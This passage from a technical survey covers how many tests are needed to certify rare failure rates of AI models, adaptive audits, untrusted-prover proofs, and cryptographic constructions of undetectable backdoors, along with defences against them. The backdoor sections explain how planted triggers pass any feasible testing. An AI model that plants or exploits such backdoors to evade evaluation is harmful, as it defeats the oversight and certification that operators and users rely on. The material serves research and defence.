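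Unlike a limit on estimating μ under a single D, this theorem covers the case where a test correctly shows that the trigger is rare in the test data, but users meet it all the time. The bound for adaptive tests contains ε where this one contains δ, because triggers scattered at random are on average equally rare under every distribution. They become common in use only if someone who knows where they are sends them, a case Srivastava handles with cryptography.

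Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint. Both theorems concern the worst models one could construct, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't imply ordinary trained models behave this way. The paper also doesn't prove matching upper bounds, which would show how many tests are enough to reduce the error.

A tester can still certify a low failure rate by bounding how much use differs from testing. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. Certifying a rate of ε in use then takes about 3k/ε tests with no failures. In the snow example, k is about 10,000. If users send anything that the test distribution could never produce, no finite k exists. Checking that the two distributions are nearly identical also takes many samples at these rates. If the probability of some event might differ between them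 by one in a million, the tester needs at least on the order of a million real inputs to notice. *WATCH* proposes continual monitoring after release, which can reveal a change once users' inputs have begun to shift.

Sometimes the tester knows which distributions the model will face. A medical model might serve K hospitals, each with its own mix of patients. Wu and colleagues ask how many tests it takes to estimate the average loss at every hospital to within r. If the hospitals have no patients in common, the number of tests can grow as K/r², since results from one hospital need not apply to another. If their patient mixes overlap, the tester can draw all the inputs from a single proposal distribution q and reweight the results for each hospital by the likelihood ratio, so that an input twice as likely at a hospital as under q counts double there.

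Very uneven weights make the estimates noisy. Wu and colleagues measure the unevenness for a hospital with distribution p by χ²(p‖q), which is the average squared likelihood ratio under q, minus one. They take the largest of these values across the hospitals and choose q to make it as small as possible. The result, V, is the χ²-radius. The number of tests then needs to be only of the order

(1 + V) ln(K/β) / r²,

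where β is the allowed probability that any of the estimates is off by more than r. Suppose each hospital's patients are spread evenly over half of a common pool, and q is uniform over the whole pool. Every likelihood ratio is 2 or 0, so V is at most 1 however many hospitals there are.

Wu and colleagues also prove that testers who draw from a single q can't avoid the dependence on V if no hospital puts vastly more weight than q on very rare inputs. Whether that condition is necessary remains open. In general, even adaptive testers can't avoid the logarithm of K.

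For rare failures, the 1/r² factor makes the number of tests impractical, since an accuracy of one in a million would take on the order of 10¹² tests. Certifying an upper limit takes fewer. In the half-pool example, no patient is more than twice as likely at any hospital as under q, so k = 2, and 6/ε tests without a failure are enough to certify every hospital at once. When distributions overlap, one set of tests can therefore cover many of them, but the number of tests needed still grows as 1/ε.

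### What a flexible audit can conclude

Many audits of AI systems involve only 10 to 50 graded cases, and the auditor picks each case after seeing the previous result. The standard formulas don't apply to samples chosen this way. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what an auditor can validly conclude from such a sample. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a given share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a required level.

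The method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor suspects that some subgroup has an accuracy of only 63%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and draws a random input from the subgroup. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If every large enough subgroup meets the required accuracy, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the auditor can therefore report a failure mode at 95% confidence, however they chose the subgroups and whenever they stopped the audit. In this example, four wrong answers in a row from the start would be enough.

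Passing the audit is much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues fix a budget and test the claim that the auditor's search will have settled on a failure mode by the time the budget runs out. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim earlier, because the search might still succeed. Even a pass at the end applies only to that particular search. It applies to the model itself if the search would eventually settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists, and then only as the budget grows without limit. If failures are scattered at random, any search with a budget far below 1/ε will probably find nothing.

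Their experiments simulated a model with a weakness in chemistry on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An auditor program that updated its prediction of the model's weak spots after every graded answer detected the weakness far more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance. The fixed-plan auditors frequently passed the defective model. When an auditor already knew where the weakness was, it needed as few as 15 to 25 graded answers to detect it.

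They also audited a real system that extracts facts such as housing stability from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst of its 28 categories. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to draw most of its cases from the weak ones.

### Red-teaming as evidence

Adaptive search works on many real systems because their failures tend to cluster or to have near misses around them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2021) reviews methods for testing aircraft, cars and robots in simulation. One safety rule it describes is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Random scenarios may almost never break such a rule, but a search program can measure how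 close the aircraft come in each simulated flight and keep adjusting the scenario to bring them closer. Someone attacking a chatbot can do much the same by rewording a prompt that drew a hesitant refusal. The randomly scattered failure set has no near misses to guide a search.

One criterion Corso and colleagues give for calling a system safe is that testers have adequately explored the possible scenarios and found no failure, but it is hard to decide what counts as adequate. For an unsuccessful search to certify that μ is at most ε, the testers must show that they would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a failure if μ were above ε. With far fewer than 3/ε tests, they can't show this if failures might be scattered at random, so they have to assume something about where the failures lie.

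Planting known faults in copies of the model can support such an assumption. A team that finds 95 out of 100 planted faults has shown that it is good at finding faults of that kind. The team must still judge whether the model's natural faults are of the same kind, which is hardest for the rarest faults because nobody has seen them.

A tester can avoid relying on that judgement by red-teaming the model, letting the developer repair it, and then running a fresh random sample. The bound comes entirely from the random sample. Fixing failures beforehand can still make the model more likely to pass, because a model has a good chance of passing only if its failure rate is well below the limit.

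## Theorems on untrusted provers: why a developer's assurance does not save samples

An outside tester who can run only a thousand tests might ask the developer for help. The tester can't take the developer's answers on trust, but checking a claim often takes far less work than deriving it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years, yet anyone who has the factors can multiply them together in an instant. If a developer could supply similarly easy-to-check evidence of a low failure rate, the tester might need far fewer than 3/ε tests.

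### Proofs about distributions

Chiesa and Gur set up the model that later work on such help has followed. An unknown distribution P assigns probabilities to N possible values. The verifier can draw independent samples from P, the prover knows P completely, and the two may exchange messages before the verifier decides. Completeness and soundness must each hold with probability at least 2/3. A claim counts as false only if P is at distance τ or more from every distribution with the claimed property. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of values. Repeating the procedure can make both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

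Suppose a warehouse has N = 1 million product codes, and its owner claims that at most half of them ever appear in orders. Without help, a verifier needs on the order of N/log N random orders to check this, because a code that hasn't appeared yet may be rare rather than unused. Given a list of half a million codes from the owner, the verifier can instead sample orders and reject the claim if any contains a code that isn't on the list. If the order distribution P is at distance τ from every distribution that uses at most half the codes, any such list omits codes with a total probability of at least τ. Each sampled order then exposes the false claim with at least that probability, so 3/τ orders are enough for 95% confidence. For τ = 1%, that is about 300 orders, even with a billion codes.

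This is the same calculation as for random tests of a model, with "not on the list" in place of "fails". With the owner's list, the verifier doesn't have to learn about a million codes, but it still needs 3/τ samples to check that codes off the list rarely appear.

### A claim the verifier could argue alone

Now suppose the claim is that all N values are equally likely. A verifier without a prover needs on the order of √N/τ² samples to check it, and Chiesa and Gur show that a verifier with a prover needs just as many.

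Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a message from the prover let a verifier test whether P is uniform with fewer samples than any tester needs alone. An honest prover sends a message only when P is uniform, and the verifier already knows the uniform distribution, so it can write the honest prover's message itself and proceed as if the prover had sent it. If P is uniform, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3, because an honest prover would have sent this message. If P is far from uniform, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, because soundness covers every possible message. The verifier has then tested uniformity alone with fewer samples than any tester needs alone, which is a contradiction.

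Chiesa and Gur state this for a single written message. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) point out that it also holds for conversations, where the verifier plays both parts, and for several provers who all know P.

Only one distribution is uniform, but Chiesa and Gur also give a more general result for properties that many distributions share. For any distribution with the property, let s be the number of samples needed to tell it from the distributions that are far from having the property. The verifier needs at least s samples, however long the written proof is. At best, the proof shows which distribution with the property to compare the samples with.

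### The same argument for failure rates

Chiesa and Gur don't discuss the failure rates of models, so the argument here is adapted from theirs. The simplest version needs almost no change. If the tester looks only at the grader's verdicts, each random test is a sample from a distribution over two values, pass and fail, and the probability of "fail" is μ. A flawless model always passes, so its verdicts follow a single known distribution, like the uniform one, whose distance from the distribution under test is exactly μ. The tester could write everything an honest developer would say about a model that always passes, so the developer's help doesn't reduce the number of tests. A prover also can't help by reducing the number of samples needed for a large N, because there are only two values.

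Real testers see the outputs as well as the verdicts, and they can ask about a particular model. They don't know what an honest developer would say about it, so they can't write the developer's messages themselves. In the adaptation, a cheating developer writes them instead.

Suppose a developer deploys a copy of a flawless model, altered to fail on a set F of inputs. As in the argument about chosen tests, each input is placed in F at random with probability ε. The developer answers every question as an honest developer would for the flawless model, including requests for test logs, explanations of how the model works and advice on which inputs to try. Until the tester tries an input in F, these answers and the copy's outputs are the same as they would be for the flawless model, so they don't depend on F. However the tester uses them to choose n inputs, the probability that all n miss F is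 at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Let c again be the probability that the tester accepts the flawless model, now with an honest developer's support. The tester then accepts the failing copy with probability at least c(1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below α takes about ln(c/α)/ε tests, the same number as without a developer. With c = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the tester needs about 2.99/ε tests, compared with 3.00/ε for a tester who always accepts flawless models. For a limit of one in a million, this saves about 10,000 tests out of 3 million. The saving comes from rejecting one flawless model in a hundred, not from the developer's answers. The proof needs the same conditions on D and F as the proof for chosen tests.

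A closely related result holds for functions. Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*, let a verifier look up an unknown function's value at any input and draw inputs from an unknown distribution. The prover can see the whole function. If the function is 1 where a model fails and 0 everywhere else, "the model never fails" becomes the claim that the function is always 0, and the function's distance from satisfying that claim is again μ. They note that any such proof system needs at least on the order of 1/ε lookups for every non-degenerate property, citing Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), *Interactive proofs of proximity*. The adaptation above adds the constant ln(c/α).

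In their own protocol, for a function with N possible inputs and any property that a suitably shallow circuit can check, the verifier makes T + O(1/ε) lookups and exchanges roughly N/T + 1/ε bits with the prover. The verifier can choose any T up to √N, so it can make fewer lookups by exchanging more bits with the prover. The O(1/ε) lookups remain for every choice of T.

### Why weaker or additional provers do not help

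Requiring soundness only against provers with limited computing power doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to certify a low failure rate. The cheating developer does only what an honest developer would do for the flawless model, so cheating takes no extra computing power. Herman and Rothblum observe that the √N/τ² lower bound for uniformity also applies to protocols with this weaker kind of soundness.

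The cheating developer needs the flawless model, or at least a way to know what an honest developer would say about it. A developer who plants a backdoor can keep a copy of the model from before they planted it, though one whose model fails by accident may have no flawless version. A certificate must still be sound against every developer who could feasibly exist, and some of them have both the flawed and the flawless version.

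The certificate can be wrong even if nobody lies. A developer who sincerely believes that the model never fails, and has never come across an input in F, may give the same answers as the cheat. The tester therefore gains nothing from being sure that the developer is sincere, because the value of the assurance depends on whether the developer could know that the model never fails.

Questioning several parties separately doesn't help either if they all back the false claim. A developer and the company that hosts the model could each give the answers an honest party would give about a flawless model, and those answers would agree. One honest party who knew of an input in F would help, because the tester could run the model on that input.

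A developer might also offer a complete description of the model by publishing a program and saying that the online service runs it. Suppose the tester reads the code and proves that the program never fails. The tester still has only black-box access to the service, which may be running something else. To certify that the program and the service differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the tester can run both on random inputs and compare the outputs, which takes 3/ε comparisons without a mismatch. Chiesa and Gur describe the same procedure for functions in general. The verifier reads a full description to check any property, then makes on the order of 1/ε random queries to the real function to check that the description fits.

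All of these attempts fail because the tester can't tell the real model from a flawless one until a test hits F. To use fewer than 3/ε tests, a protocol must let the owner of a flawless model show the tester something that the owner of the failing copy can't imitate. The weights would be a candidate if the tester could be certain that the service was using them, and commitments and succinct proofs exist partly to provide that certainty.

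### What provers do save

A prover can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when a distribution has many possible values. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, consider three properties of a distribution over N possible values: how many of the values occur, how far the distribution is from uniform, and its entropy, which measures how unpredictable a sample is. Estimating any of these without a prover takes on the order of N/log N samples, but a verifier can check a prover's claimed figure with about √N samples and two messages. When N is a trillion, the number falls from tens of billions to about a million, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

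They extend this to every property that stays the same when the values are renamed. This includes whether all the product codes in use are equally common, but not whether codes that start with 7 are common. Herman and Rothblum later removed this restriction with a protocol that works for any property a computer could check in a reasonable time from a complete table of the probabilities. The protocol takes four messages, and the verifier needs about √N/τ² samples. It relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The honest prover still has to learn the distribution, which takes around N samples or more, so the protocol shifts the work to the party who has the data.

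These requirements become large when τ is small. The factor 1/τ² is 100 at a distance of 10%, 10,000 at 1% and a trillion at one in a million. The newer theorem also assumes that τ is larger than 1/√N, since below that the prover might as well send the whole table. Herman and Rothblum's protocols therefore suit checking whether a claim about a huge distribution is roughly right, whereas certifying a failure rate of one in a million requires great precision about a distribution with two values.

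### Secret questions

How many samples a prover can save depends heavily on whether the verifier can ask questions. Without questions, the prover sends a single written proof of, say, p bits. A verifier without a prover could draw one set of samples and try all 2ᵖ possible proofs on it, accepting the claim if any works. To keep a false proof from working by luck, the verifier has to make each check far more reliable, which takes about p times as many samples. Chiesa and Gur conclude that a p-bit proof can reduce the number of samples by at most a factor of p, up to a constant.

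A verifier can do much better by asking questions if it keeps something secret from the prover. Suppose the values are numbered from 1 to N, and the prover claims that no two neighbouring numbers both occur. Chiesa and Gur's verifier draws a number, secretly adds 1 if a coin toss comes up heads, and asks the prover for the original number. If the claim is true, an honest prover can always answer, because only one of the two candidates can occur. For example, if the prover receives 58 and knows that 57 occurs, then 58 doesn't, so the original was 57. If 57 and 58 both occur, the prover has to guess whether the verifier added 1. On the order of 1/τ such questions are enough to catch a false claim, while a verifier working alone needs at least on the order of √N samples. The coin toss must stay secret because a prover who knew the result could work out the original number even if the claim were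 false.

Chiesa and Gur remark that a sample complexity of 1/τ is typically the best one can expect for any non-degenerate property. The number of samples their verifier needs no longer depends on N, but it still needs enough to detect an event of probability τ.

The trick with neighbouring numbers works because the prover can recover the original number only if the claim is true. A secret question about failure rates cannot work this way in the black-box setting, because someone who holds both the flawless model and the failing copy can answer every question that the owner of the flawless model can answer.

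### Comparing two values at a time

Herman and Rothblum's protocols still require √N samples for most of the properties they study, which is too many when the values are, say, all possible medical records. Biswas and colleagues give the verifier a stronger tool, the pairwise conditional query. The verifier names two values and receives one of them, chosen in proportion to their probabilities under P. By repeating the query on the same pair, the verifier can estimate how much more common one value is than the other.

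With this tool but no prover, a verifier needs at least on the order of N^(1/3) queries for some properties that don't depend on the values' names. For a trillion values, that is about 10,000 queries. With a prover, the number of queries and samples is a power of log N and 1/τ, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The messages are still long, at around √N values.

The verifier draws some samples and asks the prover to place each one's probability within a narrow band. It then uses pairwise queries to check whether the claimed probabilities are in the right ratios to one another. A prover can pass this check dishonestly by multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor. If P is uniform over 1,000 values, the prover can claim that it is uniform over a million, and every comparison will still show two equal probabilities. Biswas and colleagues prevent this by having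 the verifier establish the actual probabilities of a few reference values, with the prover's help, and compare the other samples with those.

Rare failures would be easy to detect with unrestricted conditional queries, in which the verifier names any set of values and receives a sample from within it, or a notice that nothing in the set ever occurs. If a tester could ask for "a random input on which this model fails", a single query would show whether μ is zero. But nobody can answer such a query without first finding a failure. The pairwise version does not help, because a query about the pair {pass, fail} is an ordinary random test.

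### Checking what someone else has learned

The untrusted prover also appears in machine learning, when a customer pays a firm to find a good rule for a task such as diagnosing a disease from test results, and wants to check the rule without repeating the work. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised this problem in 2021 as PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives the practical motive, which is that training modern models takes too much data and computing to repeat. It also constructs protocols for certain classes of yes-or-no rules in which checking the result takes less work than learning it.

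The firm usually claims that its rule is nearly as good as the best rule in some class. The relevant size is then d, the VC dimension, which measures how varied the rules in the class are, rather than N. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) explains that on the order of d/τ² samples are enough to estimate how every rule in the class performs to within τ, so a customer with that many samples could find a good rule without the firm's help. Under Herman and Rothblum's newer protocol, if the firm trained its rule on N labelled examples, the customer can check that the rule is nearly the best using about √N/τ² draws from the data. When N is close to d and d is a million, the factor multiplying 1/τ² falls from a million to about a thousand.

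Bun and colleagues connect the customer's problem with the simpler problem of checking whether any rule in a limited class can distinguish two distributions. They turn tests for this into verification protocols, including one for rules that pick out a union of separate rectangles in the data.

Sometimes the firm makes a stronger claim, that its rule is hardly ever wrong. The customer then doesn't need to know about any other rule, so the number of cases needed doesn't depend on d. If a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure, certifying a failure rate of at most ε takes 3/ε labelled cases without an error.

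The table lists how many samples the verifier needs to check each of these claims, omitting constants (except in the last row) and most logarithmic factors. The row marked with an asterisk counts pairwise queries as well as samples.

| Claim | Without a prover | With a prover |
|---|---|---|
| At most half of the N values occur | N/log N | 1/τ |
| No two neighbouring values occur | at least √N | 1/τ |
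| All N values are equally likely | √N/τ² | √N/τ² |
| The entropy is as stated | N/log N | √N times a power of 1/τ |
| Any property checkable from a full table | up to about N for many properties | √N/τ² |
| Any property that ignores the values' names* | at least N^(1/3) for some | a power of log N and 1/τ |
| A learned rule is nearly the best in its class | d/τ² | √d/τ², for about d training examples |
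| A model's failure rate is at most ε (95% confidence) | 3/ε | 3/ε |

### Claims with a witness and claims without one

A prover can help a great deal with the opposite claim, that a model does fail. One failing input proves it, because anyone can run the model on that input and see the failure, no matter who supplied the input. No single input can prove the absence of failures.

A prover can even show, with few runs of the model, that failures are common enough to matter. Suppose a former employee says that a chatbot fails whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. Without running the model, the tester searches the service's logs, which define D, and finds the phrase in two prompts per million. The tester then draws five of those prompts at random and runs the model on them, and it fails on all five. If the model failed on fewer than half of the prompts with the phrase, the chance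 of this would be below 1 in 32, or about 3%. The tester can therefore conclude, with about 97% confidence, that μ is at least one in a million, whereas showing that μ is at most one in a million takes 3 million tests.

Canonne and colleagues found a similar contrast for uniformity. In their example, a seller of data wants to convince a buyer that the data contain something interesting, and so claims that their distribution P is far from uniform. The buyer secretly tosses a coin to choose between a real sample from P and a value drawn uniformly at random, sends the result to the seller, and asks which it is. If P is uniform, the two look the same, so the seller is right half the time with any strategy. If P is at distance τ from uniform, a seller who knows P can be right with probability (1 + τ)/2 by answering "real" whenever the value is at least as likely under P as under the uniform distribution.

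Suppose P is uniform over only half of the N values, which puts it at distance 1/2 from the uniform distribution over all N. The honest seller is then right three times in four. About 40 rounds are enough to distinguish this from guessing, with a 5% chance of error either way, whether N is a thousand or a trillion. Proving to the buyer that a distribution over a trillion values is uniform would take on the order of a million samples. Without a prover, showing that P is uniform takes as many samples as showing that it isn't, since a tester who can tell the two cases apart can report either one. With a prover, the number depends on which claim the prover has to support, because the seller can beat chance only when the distribution is non-uniform.

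The number of rounds is constant only for a fixed distance τ. As τ shrinks, so does the honest seller's advantage over guessing, and the buyer needs about 11/τ² rounds of this basic game to detect it. At a distance of one in a million, that is about 11 trillion rounds. The former employee's phrase works much better for rare events because the tester then knows where to look.

A developer could also try the reverse, naming a set S of inputs and claiming that every failure lies inside it. Suppose the tester finds from logs that S has probability ε/2. To certify that the total failure rate is at most ε, the tester must then show that failures outside S have probability at most ε/2. That takes about 6/ε random tests, twice as many as the tester would need if they ignored the developer's claim. Naming S saves tests only if the developer can also prove that the model never fails outside it.

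## Cryptographic constructions: triggers that no efficient test can find

A tester who runs too few tests may certify a model whose failure rate is above ε. Cryptography makes it possible to build a model that has a negligible failure rate under D, and so is correctly certified, but still fails whenever a particular person wants it to.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model, then quietly sells applicants instructions for altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, so that the model approves the loan. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can make sure that these tests find nothing.

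### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which takes training data and returns a model, with a malicious one, which takes the same data and returns a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can quickly make a slight change to an input that changes the model's output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model.

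An algorithm is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter, which we can think of as the length of the key. Any such algorithm must have almost the same chance of answering "backdoored" for both kinds of model, with a difference that shrinks faster than one over any power of the parameter. The guarantee doesn't cover algorithms with unlimited time, since they could try every key.

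There are two main versions, one for algorithms with black-box access to the model and one for algorithms with white-box access.

### A black-box guarantee for every model

The black-box result covers every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker, depend on the same assumption. If testers without the key could find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, they could use the same method to forge a signature.

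This holds however the tester chooses the inputs, and even if the tester can read the model's code. The code may show that the model has a backdoor, but it doesn't help anyone find an input that sets it off. The randomly scattered triggers in Srivastava's bound for adaptive tests are easier to find from the code. Someone who read the hash function there could evaluate it on about 1/ε inputs, without running the model, and expect to find a trigger.

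The bank can't get the key by catching the firm's customers either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that someone who has seen many triggering inputs still can't produce a new one. The bank also can't count on further training to remove the backdoor, because a malicious firm can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged.

### A trigger with probability 2⁻¹²⁸

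Suppose that a random input from D sets off the backdoor with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Certifying a bound that low would take about 10³⁹ random tests. A tester who ran a billion billion tests a second would wait about ten trillion years on average for the first failure, hundreds of times the age of the universe. A service that received a billion queries a day from D would wait about 10²⁷ years.

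Suppose the bank's tester draws 3 million of last year's applications at random, sees no failures, and certifies that μ is at most one in a million. If the backdoor is the model's only fault, the certificate is true, and μ is far below one in a million. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that a backdoor has to be rare under D to be undetectable, because a model that often failed on ordinary inputs would be easy to tell from an honestly trained one.

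But the applications that the firm's customers submit are not sampled from last year's, and the model fails on every application from a customer. If ten customers apply each day among a million honest applicants, the model fails on about one application in 100,000, ten times the certified limit.

A certificate of a low failure rate can still be true of a model with a backdoor, but a low failure rate in testing no longer implies safety in use. How much this matters depends on who sends the inputs. An operator who worries about accidents among ordinary users can still rely on a certificate for D, as long as D describes those users. But if users can profit from a failure, the operator needs a claim about every input they could send, and no value of μ under D provides one.

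### Srivastava's trapdoor theorem

Srivastava proves a theorem about a trigger of b bits that appears with probability 2⁻ᵇ in testing and probability 1 in use. The theorem relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. The model computes this function internally, the party who supplies the inputs in use holds the trapdoor, and the evaluator has only black-box access. Under these conditions, no efficient evaluator can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than chance.

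If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most kμ. This example also shows that this bound can be worthless. With b = 128, k is 2¹²⁸ and μ is 2⁻¹²⁸, so the bound is 1.

The theorem requires that the evaluator can't compute the function, even in the easy direction. An input is a trigger when the function maps one half to the other, so an evaluator who could compute the function would choose one half, calculate the other, and see the model fail on the first test. Srivastava states this condition and shows that the separation doesn't hold without it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an evaluator who can extract the function from the weights. The signature-based result from 2022 doesn't need the condition, because anyone can check a digital signature but only the holder of the key can make one.

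I think the theorem also needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one Srivastava states. A one-way function can have a few input-output pairs that everyone knows. For example, the trapdoor function RSA maps 1 to itself whatever the key, so an evaluator could try that pair first. Requiring the function's values to be unpredictable without the key would fix this, and cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

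### White-box guarantees

The white-box result from 2022 is much narrower than the black-box one. It covers models that learn from random features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights and training data. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. A similar result covers another kind of network with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption.

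In both cases, the firm runs the training algorithm faithfully on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. So a bank that verified every training step would also have to verify where the random numbers came from.

White-box undetectability is a serious obstacle to certifying robustness, the claim that no small change to an input makes the model fail. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust models, and an efficient certifier accepts them 99% of the time. If a firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in models of this type, the certifier must also accept the backdoored models almost exactly 99% of the time, because otherwise someone could use it to detect the backdoor.

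That argument works only if the honest models are robust. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently outperform someone who has it. A certifier could then rightly reject both the honest and the backdoored models.

Their own result covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random one that compresses its input, the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. The failure is also of a different kind. Anyone with the key can take any input and find a different one that gets nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.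 In a test on clothing images, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for two different ankle boots.

Bogdanov and colleagues call their backdoors statistically undetectable because even unlimited computing power barely helps a detector. If the first layer compresses its input by a factor of r, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models shrinks roughly as 1/√r, while the advantage of having the key grows roughly as 2ʳ. With r = 100, the distance bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that flags backdoored models ten percentage points more often than honest ones.

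Other work extends the 2022 results to models closer to those in use. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers a class of neural networks and language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and even the construction's honest models must contain scrambled programs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) instead addresses multilayer image classifiers that have already been trained.

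*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites a construction that plants a backdoor in a transformer, the standard type of network for language models. No efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. The construction is not fully undetectable in the white-box setting, so someone who inspects the weights might still find signs of the backdoor.

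### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an honest model, then receives a trigger drawn at random from D. The attacker alters the model so that its output changes on the trigger, but on at most a fraction μ of inputs overall. The defender, who has white-box access, receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to say which.

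If computing time doesn't matter, the defender can win almost every time when μ is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of models. The defender collects the suspect model's outputs on random inputs, learns a new model from them, and checks whether the new model agrees with the suspect model on the input in question. Because the trigger is rare, the random inputs almost certainly miss the altered behaviour, so the new model predicts what the honest model would have done. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote.

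For d = 1 million and μ = 2⁻¹²⁸, learning each new model from a billion random inputs keeps the defender's chance of losing to about 0.3%. This defence is easier when the failure rate is so low that testing could never find a failure.

The general version of the learning step takes exponential time, so it isn't practical. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can compute anything such circuits can, so an attacker who can choose the weights freely may be able to defeat every efficient defence.

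Defending decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, takes very little compute. Suppose D is uniform, each question is about one bit of the input, and the altered tree differs from the original on at most a fraction 2⁻¹²⁸ of inputs. The trigger's paths through the two trees must then contain at least 128 questions in total, because with fewer, the trees would differ on too many inputs. At least one of the paths must therefore have 64 or more questions.

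The defender can flag any input whose path through the tree has 64 or more questions. In an honest tree with a million end points, a random input follows a path that long with probability below one in ten trillion. Checking an input takes one run of the tree and no random samples.

Some rare triggers leave no such obvious trace. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, in which a logical formula gives the wrong answer on a single input. Every gate in the formula still receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for unusual activity at individual gates would find none.

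The main limitation of these results is that they assume the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues make this assumption because an attacker who could choose both the trigger and the original model could make the honest and altered cases look the same. The firm that sells loan approvals chooses its own triggers, so the positive results don't cover it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

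*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the program always answers x + y wrongly when asked directly.

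Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the input and D is uniform over a convex region, one with no holes or dents. To get a prediction for an input that an attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two random points on a line through that input, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the results. The two points are related, but each alone is distributed like a draw from D. If the model is badly wrong on one input in a million under D, the probability that at least one of the two answers is badly wrong is at most two in a million, whatever input the attacker chose. Repeating the process and taking the median reduces the risk further.

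The method needs only black-box access, and it makes a certificate for D useful even when an attacker chooses the inputs. Random tests can check that the model is usually accurate under D, and the extrapolation extends that accuracy to every input in the region. The defender doesn't have to trust the developer, but must know that the true answers have the right structure.

The model must be very accurate because extrapolation magnifies small errors. To estimate a house's price to within £1,000 from 1,000 features, the basic version needs a model that is within 5 pence on nearly all random inputs. A second version reduces the magnification if the noise in the true prices is harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. They describe these results as preliminary evidence that such techniques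 could work on real systems. Nobody has shown that good answers to a chatbot's prompts have any comparable structure.

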